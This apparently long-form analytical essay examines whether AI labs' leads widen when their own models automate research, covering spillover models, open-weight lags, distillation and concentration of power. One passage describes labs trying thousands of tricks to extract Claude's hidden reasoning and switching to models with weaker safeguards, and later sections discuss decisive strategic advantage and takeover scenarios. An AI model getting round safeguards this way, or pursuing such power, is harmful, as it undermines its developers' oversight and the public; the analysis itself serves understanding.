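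Under the new policy, Fable 5 would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 whenever the classifier flagged a request. Software that called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the change made the limits more transparent but possibly broader. Willison welcomed the change but said it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

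The switch to Opus 4.8 also complicates the estimate of the gap between internal and public models. Dianne Na Penn, a product leader at Anthropic, told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. Those aren't AECI points, so they can't be added to Brinton's 5. But for someone building a large model, the best Claude on sale was in effect Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos 5 or something newer. The gap was therefore widest for the customers with the best chance of catching up. Those customers could use another lab's model, which is probably the main reason the limits didn't hold them back more.

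It is less clear whether the limits still apply. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced lifting them, and Dylan Patel's complaint that customers can't use the public model to make AI systems run more efficiently suggests that at least some remain. The company has since released Fable 5.1 and could have narrowed or widened the classifiers with any update. Customers would notice their own refusals but can't easily find out how often other people get them.

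## Does a lab's lead grow when its own AI does the research?

A lab that speeds up its research with its own AI can get further ahead in capability even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. But rivals also learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and copying its models. Whether the lead grows depends largely on whether the leader advances faster than rivals learn from it. Nobody has directly measured how fast rivals learn this way, but the time free models take to match the best commercial ones gives a rough idea.

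### Months and capability

If one lab is three months behind another and research at both becomes ten times faster, those three months will contain ten times as much progress. The leading lab's models, which used to give slightly better answers, might then be a generation ahead.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a race between two countries' AI programmes and measures the lead in several ways. The capability gap is how much better the leader is today. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

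### A simple model of a lead

Let A be the leader's capability, measured by how fast its AI can do research, and let B be the follower's. If better AI speeds up research in direct proportion, the leader improves at the rate

A′ = ρA

where A′ is the change in A per year and ρ (rho) is the speed of improvement. With ρ = 1, capability grows 2.7 times in a year, and with ρ = 4 it grows about 55 times. The lower figure is close to the recent pace by one measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at a ρ of about 0.94.

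The follower does its own research at the same rate and also learns from the leader:

B′ = ρB + κ(A − B)

Here κ (kappa) is the speed of spillover. A κ of 1.2 a year means that the follower picks up about 10% of the remaining gap each month. Subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's gives the change in the gap:

A′ − B′ = (ρ − κ)(A − B)

The gap therefore grows only if ρ is larger than κ. With ρ = 1, it halves in about 0.7 years if κ = 2 and doubles in about 1.4 years if κ = 0.5.

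The follower can get closer to the leader in percentage terms even while the absolute gap grows. Suppose the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 80, with ρ = 1 and κ = 0.5. After 1.4 years the leader is at 400 and the follower at 360. The gap has doubled from 20 to 40, but the follower has gone from 80% of the leader's capability to 90%, and from 2.7 months behind to 1.3. As long as the follower's own research grows as fast as the leader's, any spillover will shrink the percentage gap. For a lasting percentage lead, the leader needs some other advantage, such as more computing power or a ρ that keeps rising.

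### Renting the leader's AI

A follower may also be able to buy research from the leader. Suppose it does all its work with the leader's AI but gets each version after a release lag of δ (delta) years. If it has as much computing power as the leader, then

B′ = ρA(t − δ)

where A(t − δ) is the leader's capability δ years ago. The follower repeats the leader's progress δ years late, so its capability tends towards e^(−ρδ) times the leader's. The gap as a share of A tends towards 1 − e^(−ρδ):

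| Release lag | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 3 months | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 6 months | 39% | 63% | 86% |

A lab can therefore leave its customers much further behind without changing its release policy. If ρ rose from 1 to 4, the lab would have to cut a three-month lag to about three weeks to keep the gap at 22%. In 2026, Anthropic's public models lagged its internal ones by roughly two months on average. That lag would put customers 15% behind at ρ = 1 and 49% behind at ρ = 4.

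The effect is much larger if the lab stops releasing new versions and customers have to keep using the last one. Their research then continues at a constant speed while the lab's accelerates. A customer that started level with the lab would have 74% of its capability after a year at ρ = 1, but only 9% at ρ = 4.

### What the model leaves out

In the rental model, both labs have the same computing power, which is rarely true of a lab and its customers. If quadrupling a lab's research computing only doubles its speed, as Gan assumes, a customer with a quarter of the leader's computing would work at half speed and end up with half the capability it would otherwise have. With a three-month lag and ρ = 1, it would be 61% behind the leader instead of 22%. The shortage of computing would hurt it as much as waiting another eight months for each model. At ρ = 4, the same shortage would hurt it only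 as much as waiting another two months, so delays matter more, relative to computing power, as research speeds up.

A follower that relies on its own AI and on spillover may also improve more slowly from its own research, at a rate r below ρ. Its capability then settles at κ/(κ + ρ − r) of the leader's. For example, with ρ = 1, r = 0.5 and κ = 1.3, it has 72% of the leader's capability and is 3.9 months behind. If both labs' own research becomes four times faster but spillover doesn't, the follower drops to 39% of the leader's capability while its lag shortens to 2.8 months, so someone judging by the lag alone would wrongly conclude that it was catching up.

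The assumption about returns matters even more over long periods. A constant ρ means that every improvement in AI speeds up research proportionally, as if easy ideas never ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as growth that gets faster as the technology improves, without more outside inputs such as chips. It reports that studies of past software and AI progress did not find such acceleration without additional feedback loops. If returns diminish, a fixed lag will matter less over time. Suppose making the AI four times better only doubles the rate of progress. A customer three months late would be 44% behind after one year but only 5% behind after ten.

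Some work also takes time no matter how many agents a lab has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that long training runs could limit the pace of progress even if each generation improved more on the one before. But AI systems are taking over a growing share of research tasks, which raises ρ. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this effect has been stronger lately, at least at one company.

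In the simple model, the leader also learns nothing from anyone else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead treats labs as a network in which each builds on its own improvements and some of the others'. In this network, labs with strong internal feedback and little exchange gradually drift apart as small differences build up over successive cycles.

Exchange between labs can also speed up all of them. Suppose each improvement at a lab leads to 0.9 further improvements there, so progress dies out unless people keep adding to it. If each improvement also leads to 0.2 improvements at a second, similar lab, and the second lab's work helps the first just as much, then each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total and progress sustains itself. A leader that cuts off all exchange might therefore widen its lead but advance more slowly than it otherwise would.

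### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to study, because anyone can test them. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. When it repeated the comparison in May 2026, the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points.

Later figures are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, the same lag would mean tasks four times as long. Mozilla finds that open models are currently improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months,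 although one or two releases can change such a trend.

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of computing power, so that can't be the only thing that determines how fast a follower catches up.

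These figures probably make followers look closer than they are. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Adding Anthropic's average internal lead of roughly two months would put Kimi about five months behind what a leading lab's own researchers were using. The lag also varies by subject. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers may pay more attention to popular benchmarks than to tests like these, so the overall figures may understate the lag.

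A steady lag doesn't reveal κ, because followers do their own research too. In the model with ρ = 1, all of these combinations leave the follower about four months behind:

- κ = 2.5, if the follower makes no progress by itself
- κ = 1.3, if its own research grows half as fast as the leader's
- κ = 0.5, if its own research grows 80% as fast

Gan's example uses a figure similar to the middle one. In it, spillover closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, a rate of about 1.3 a year, and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this rate from an assumed six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time rather than measuring it. Both assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

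With κ = 1.3 in the first model, the capability gap would halve every two years at the average pace of algorithmic progress since 2019 (ρ = 0.94). If ρ doubled and spillover stayed the same, the gap would instead double every fourteen months. This is only a rough illustration, since Gan's capability scale doesn't measure the same thing as algorithmic efficiency. Spillover might also speed up, because a follower can use its own AI agents to work out what the leader did.

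### Copying, hiring and theft

Distillation is the best documented channel of spillover, though most of the evidence comes from companies that object to it. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic alleged in a letter to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba were responsible for another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

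The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are larger still:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
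| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. The labs especially wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. One lab tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting this reasoning, and then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

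Several of these companies also used Claude as an automated research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to develop training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these labs were getting a research service that Anthropic had refused to sell them.

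Others dispute the accusations or what they mean. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check its counts. But Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

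Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. SCSP, an American policy institute, is worried about distillation, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from China's own engineering progress. The gap between the best US and Chinese models on the Epoch index fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was also slightly longer in early 2026 than in 2025, despite the millions of copied exchanges. Distillation may have kept followers from falling further behind an accelerating leader, or it may matter less than Anthropic believes.

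Distillation depends on the leader's release policy. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. When it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab can therefore prevent almost all distillation of its best model by keeping it to itself. Safeguards on a public model also help, but less reliably. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills, then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

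Nobody seems to have good figures for the other channels. Staff moves may matter less as labs automate their research, because no single employee will know everything that thousands of agents have tried, and the agents can't leave for a competitor. Labs can also keep useful findings unpublished, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

Theft of a model's weights is rarer but could do far more damage. The thief would get the leader's whole automated research team at once, which would cut a lead of many months to the age of the stolen model. The thief could also ignore the owner's safeguards and usage limits, but would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

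Stopping all these channels would be difficult and might help less than expected. When Gan halves the rate of spillover, the follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. The extra three months could be valuable in a fast race, but the follower's own research still closes much of the gap.

### What a fixed lag could cost

*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay written in June 2026, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a delay could matter in a few years. The figures show how many times faster AI would make the software side of AI research. They compare the best model inside a lab with models that are three and six months older:

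| Date in the forecast | Newest internal model | Three months older | Six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, when AI can automate coding | 2.8× | 2×? | 1.5×? |
| February 2029, when AI beats top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029, when AI is superintelligent | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

With a three-month lag, the lab's researchers would be 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast in February 2029, and 20 times as fast by May 2029. These gaps grow faster than the simple model predicts because ρ keeps rising. Between November 2028 and February 2029, the lab's speed-up would grow as if ρ were about 9.

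The June figures are guesses, marked with question marks in the essay. The essay also says the table probably overestimates the gap, since outsiders (mainly safety researchers, auditors and other independent groups) will mostly work on things that AI speeds up less than software research. That caveat would apply less to a rival lab, which would use the model for software research, although it would also have its own AI to fall back on.

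The author thinks that labs might not release such models at all, and that they would more likely than not reach superintelligence before widely releasing a superhuman AI researcher. The essay was written when the best models were off the market, which may have encouraged this view. Withholding superhuman AI researchers would cost labs some of the revenue that pays for their research. If the author is right, the lag columns in the table understate how far behind outsiders would be, because they would fall further behind every day.

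### Computing power limits both sides

A speed-up of 1,700 times is hard to reconcile with a limited supply of chips. Agents can write code and propose experiments very quickly, but they need chips to run those experiments. On Gan's assumption about returns to computing, a lab would need 100 times as much research computing to go ten times faster with the same AI. Better AI can help by choosing more informative experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it matched human experts with less than half the computing, but a gain of that size is far too small to remove the limit.

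Followers also need chips to train on copied answers, run rented or stolen models at scale, and do their own experiments. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and sees this as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research would run at only about 13% of the leader's pace even if both had equally good AI. If the leader stopped, that follower would need 12 months to close a six-month gap, while a follower with as much computing as the leader would need 4.4.

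More computing power can also shorten the time a follower needs to catch up, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Gan supposes that both countries stop improving their AI but keep doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that restarted its research as this pause began would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted one year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it restarted two years in, 5.7 months.

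If computing power is the main limit on research, a lab with slightly better AI can't pull far ahead of a competitor that has just as many chips. A lab with far fewer chips can't easily catch up either, even if it rents the same AI. A shortage of computing power would therefore tend to keep the few companies with the largest data centres close to one another and ahead of everyone else.

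## Could one lab out-innovate the rest of the world?

Some people think one lab's automated researchers could produce more new technology than everyone else combined. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, long before any lab had such researchers.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a blog post in which Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret. It uses its tools to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

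The closest real example he discussed was the team of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s they built computer tools partly to help themselves build better ones. Their work was years ahead of its time, but they never outgrew the rest of the computer industry.

Hanson's doubts rest on what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than many small ones (Bergal 2019). He expects mostly small ones, as in earlier technological revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which helped people invent steam engines, which helped other people invent railways. If AI develops like this, any one company will make only a small part of the improvements it depends on and will have to buy or copy the rest.

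Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He thought a few deep insights into how intelligence works could be enough to start this. Human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think the brain's methods of reasoning were close to the best possible.

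The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of improvement as the amount of skilled design work divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. At first people do most of this work, including outsiders whose published ideas the project borrows. After a crossover point, the project's own AI does most of it, and recursive self-improvement drives further progress. The project can also copy a digital researcher as soon as it has the hardware, while a human researcher takes decades to raise and train.

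Events since 2008 have supported parts of both views. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using any human games, and within days was better than the program that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this line of work as strong evidence against Hanson, who had expected AI to need much of civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on Overcoming Bias, that one big advance shouldn't change our view of AI progress much, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change our view of earthquakes. He conceded that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

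The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was arguably another big insight. It works for text, images, sound and robot control, so it is the kind of general insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But it was not local to one lab. Google's researchers published it, competitors built their businesses on it, and the models learned from text that a large part of humanity had written. To put one lab far ahead of everyone else, an insight also has to stay secret.

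### Slightly worse AI comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to doubt that one group will suddenly leave everyone behind. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so someone will probably build it first, and it would already transform the economy. He therefore expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A lab with the best AI would have to compete with a world already using something almost as good.

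This argument works only if outsiders can get the slightly worse version. If a lab builds both versions and sells neither, research outside the lab doesn't speed up. Competitors can still supply outsiders with their own models, as they do now, but they would have to stay close behind the leader without access to its models.

Christiano's view has become more alarming. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that on current trends there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for humans to compete with. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and growth then exploded, the 2018 forecast would be wrong.

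### How productive the lab would have to be

Some simple arithmetic shows how hard it would be for one lab to match everyone else. Suppose the lab has a share s of the world's research input, such as money, and each unit of input produces the same amount of research everywhere. The lab produces s and everyone else produces 1 − s. If the lab becomes m times as productive per unit, it produces sm, so it matches the rest of the world when

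m = (1 − s)/s

A lab with 1% of the world's research input has to be 99 times as productive per unit of input as everyone else to match their total output. If everyone else then buys an AI research service that triples their output, the lab has to be 3 × 99 = 297 times as productive as they were before.

The seller of that service would probably benefit from it too. A lab that triples its own output needs a further 33-fold improvement to match the rest of the world if it keeps the service to itself, or a further 99-fold improvement if it also sells the service to everyone. This gives a lab that wants to outdo the whole world a strong reason not to sell, but it matters much less to a lab that only wants to make money.

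A leading lab accounts for a small share of the world's spending on research and development, which is very roughly $3 trillion a year. Dylan Patel's estimates suggest that 60% of Anthropic's $8.945 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and model development. If so, Anthropic was spending about $11 billion a year on research computing, or 0.36% of the world total, before salaries. The company has grown quickly since then, and its third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to research, it would have been only 2.3% of the world total.

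No reliable total exists for AI research alone. If five frontier labs of roughly equal size did nearly all of it, each would do about 20%.

| Comparison | Lab's share | Productivity needed to match the rest | If the rest triple their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, counting only Anthropic's research computing | 0.36% | 277× | 830× |
| All research, round figure | 1% | 99× | 297× |
| All research, counting all of Anthropic's costs | 2.3% | 42× | 127× |
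| AI research only | 20% | 4× | 12× |

Much of the dispute is about which row to use. People who think superintelligent AI could quickly do all other research compare the lab with other AI labs, and a factor of four sounds achievable to them. Those who think new drugs, materials and machines will still need their own laboratories and factories compare it with all research, and a factor of 99 sounds absurd. The factor of four is the better guide to whether a lab could dominate AI, but it would still have to turn its AI into other technology.

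The formula also treats the lab's share as fixed, but Bostrom argues that it isn't. The world has about ten million human researchers. If a lab ran ten million AI researchers, each as good as a human, it would have half of the world's research labour and m would be 1, though its share measured in money might still be small. Copying researchers is cheap compared with copying laboratories, so the formula is too pessimistic about mathematics and software and probably about right for anything that needs a lot of equipment.

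A lab can be well ahead of the rest of the world without innovating as much as everyone else combined. It can read others' papers and buy their products while keeping its own discoveries secret, so its technology combines the world's progress with its own, even if its own contribution is small.

### Could a lab become that much faster?

No lab is close to these figures yet, since METR put Anthropic's speed-up at only about twofold. Rivals also use automated research, so Anthropic's advantage over them is smaller than that.

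The limit on future gains depends partly on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example, based on a standard economic formula, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30 times, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. By the arithmetic above, a 30-fold gain would let any lab with more than about 3% of the input (1/31) outdo all the others combined if they stood still. A lab with a fifth of AI research would easily pass that threshold, but a lab with 1% would fall far short. The result is very sensitive to the formula's settings, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

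Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a rapid software-driven explosion is possible but unlikely to come soon. In a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil described a lab with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Its AI would learn to use both so much more efficiently that the lab might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, because he thought there was too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. He expects labs to fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear.

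Erdil is more sceptical than Kokotajlo, but his position doesn't support the view that Hanson settled the question, since a one in five chance of one lab getting that far ahead would be a serious possibility. Erdil has also become less sceptical. His median date for full automation is now 2040, while an earlier interview by Patel with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu has a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

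The METR estimate bears on this disagreement too. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, treats it as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He separates the two claims because a lab could automate everything and still find each improvement harder than the one before. A twofold speed-up shows that AI already helps a lot, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen once humans are no longer involved.

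Some improvements also help much only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks such techniques weaken the case for an explosion only slightly. They also weaken Hanson's case, since a university group with a few chips would see a 10% gain, decide the idea wasn't worth pursuing, and leave a rich lab to discover the larger gain. Fewer outsiders can contribute to frontier AI than to most earlier technologies.

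### What a lab has to buy

Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 response on Overcoming Bias to Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model. This time he discussed lumpy tasks, groups of jobs that one system or company must do together because splitting them up would be much less efficient. He compared the fear of a few all-powerful AI systems to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm does best to make what it must coordinate closely with its main business or can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy everything else.

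This fits most of what a lab uses, but automated AI research may be an exception. It is closely tied to the lab's own models, codebase and secrets, so Hanson's reasoning would favour keeping it in-house. Hanson also pointed out that some policies favour large firms, such as regulations with high fixed costs and taxes on trade between companies but not within them. He suggested that people worried about giant AI companies should start by changing those policies.

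A lab that kept all its research in-house would still depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and money. Anthropic rents Google's chips, which factories in Asia make with equipment from around the world. The most advanced chips require machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. Anthropic's deal with Google is for 3.5 gigawatts, about the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. Anthropic also can't meet its spending commitments without customers or very patient investors.

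These suppliers have power over the lab even if they can't match its research. They can raise prices, favour a competitor or obey a government that tells them to stop supplying it. Better AI would help the lab design chips and power stations, but the lab would still have to wait for someone to build them. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) concludes that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also involved making chips would spread it across many countries and industries. A lab therefore has the best chance of out-innovating the rest of the world before it needs much new hardware.

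### Data that a lab can't produce by itself

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a lab cut off from the economy would also run out of useful things to learn. AI systems become good at what they can practise. Labs have plenty of material for practising programming because the finished code is the job itself, but for most other work the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, no lab has a large record of which drone designs helped Ukraine most, or of every step in negotiating with the Houthis.

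Learning more efficiently wouldn't help if the relevant data didn't exist. Simulations wouldn't always help either, because some information appears only when customers choose between real products. Reed gives the example of a twelve-hour board game he plays. He spends weeks preparing strategies for it, but they are useless within minutes of starting to play against other people.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests without getting much better at the work they represent. This already happens with programming. On one well-known test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

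Dwarkesh Patel disagrees about AI research itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he lists measures of general progress that a lab could run inside its own data centre, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped pay for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

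Davidson gives a fuller reply to arguments like Reed's in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that a trained model often does badly outside the tasks it has practised, but says the learning method usually works on other tasks too. A program trained to master chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can master both. Automated researchers could therefore invent a very efficient learning method inside a data centre and then apply it to real jobs. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from.

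Davidson accepts that a lack of data would slow the software explosion. Current models understand today's methods partly because millions of people have written about them. An AI that invents a new method has no such writing to learn from and must generate its own examples. Training data also becomes harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the software explosion take more than twice as long, though he thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

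Companies might also refuse to share what they know. Davidson points out that AI firms currently attract business customers by promising "we will never train on your data". He expects labs to pay very high prices for the data, or to train a separate model that only the company supplying it can use. Competition would then force the remaining companies to share their data too. That seems plausible for call centres and accounting firms, but less so for armies or for drug companies that suspect the lab of planning to compete with them.

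Patel and Davidson have the better argument about AI research, which produces many of its own tests and much of its own data. Reed's argument is stronger for the rest of the economy, at least until someone demonstrates the very efficient learning method that Davidson expects. A lab could therefore get far ahead in AI while remaining mediocre at most other things. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

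Reed's view also gives labs a reason to sell, because their customers supply the problems. But he thinks labs could also find problems by entering industries one at a time and doing the work themselves. That would look a lot like the last stage of UberTool's plan.

### Outgrowing the world economy

Even a lab or country with no lead in most kinds of research might overtake the rest of the world by growing faster. Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have usually grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, so a country that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large. But if AI can do all work, including physical work, then more output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth may then get faster as an economy gets bigger. Davidson models this with

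Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the speed.

Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with k = 0.001 a year. The larger economy grows by 6% a year at first and the smaller one by 4%, and both rates rise with output. The larger economy's share of total output rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it must stop holding before then, but a modest lead could become enormous first.

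Trade makes this harder. The US has about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks the US might get there. Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the US about 70%. (The eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, from 25:75 to 200:75.)

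The US would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology. Davidson is least certain about this step and thinks it would take a large, coordinated effort. American AI companies would compete to sell to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the US. An AI that taught a German factory to build better robots would leave Germany with the robots and much of the knowledge. Blocking these sales would make the US poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a group of allies excluding authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power, would be most likely to try.

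A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes this, arguing that fully automated research would leave no humans to leak the secrets and no team for a human spy to join. On this view, even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The comment may be right about secret methods, but a customer could still take apart a robot to learn how it works.

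Davidson thinks one company outgrowing the world is less likely, but still "strikingly plausible". A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped competitors. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (productive buildings, machines and other equipment) before another company caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital. If the company started with $1 trillion of equipment that could build more of itself, nine doublings would take it to $512 trillion. If a rival would catch up in nine months, the company would have to double its equipment every month.

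Davidson originally expected each doubling to take about a year once AI could do all human work, or soon after, so nine doublings would take about nine years. A company that started with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would need twelve doublings. He later decided that he should have considered the more powerful AI that would exist after a software explosion, and that AI might build much faster. It would still have to learn to run mines and factories, which a model trained in a data centre would never have done, before any government stepped in.

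## Would a research lead give one actor a decisive advantage?

A lab that outpaces everyone else in research still has to turn its discoveries into power. It would need a large lead in AI, then weapons, wealth or political influence that others couldn't match, and time to use them before anyone stopped it. Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage requires the leader to be capable of "complete world domination". Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the leader might never use that ability, or might use it only to halt all competing AI projects, which Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act".

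### How large the lead has to be

Bostrom thought that whether a research lead gives one actor a decisive advantage depends mainly on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, that the leading project in earlier technology races was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival three months behind won't have started a two-week takeoff when the leader finishes, but it will be most of the way through a three-year one. Even then, the rival could be much weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress may be fastest at the end.

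No particular level of AI guarantees a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the US would not necessarily gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China. China would probably keep its power if its AI stayed nearly as good. But a small lead could grow quickly if one side automated its AI research and rivals couldn't learn from it fast enough.

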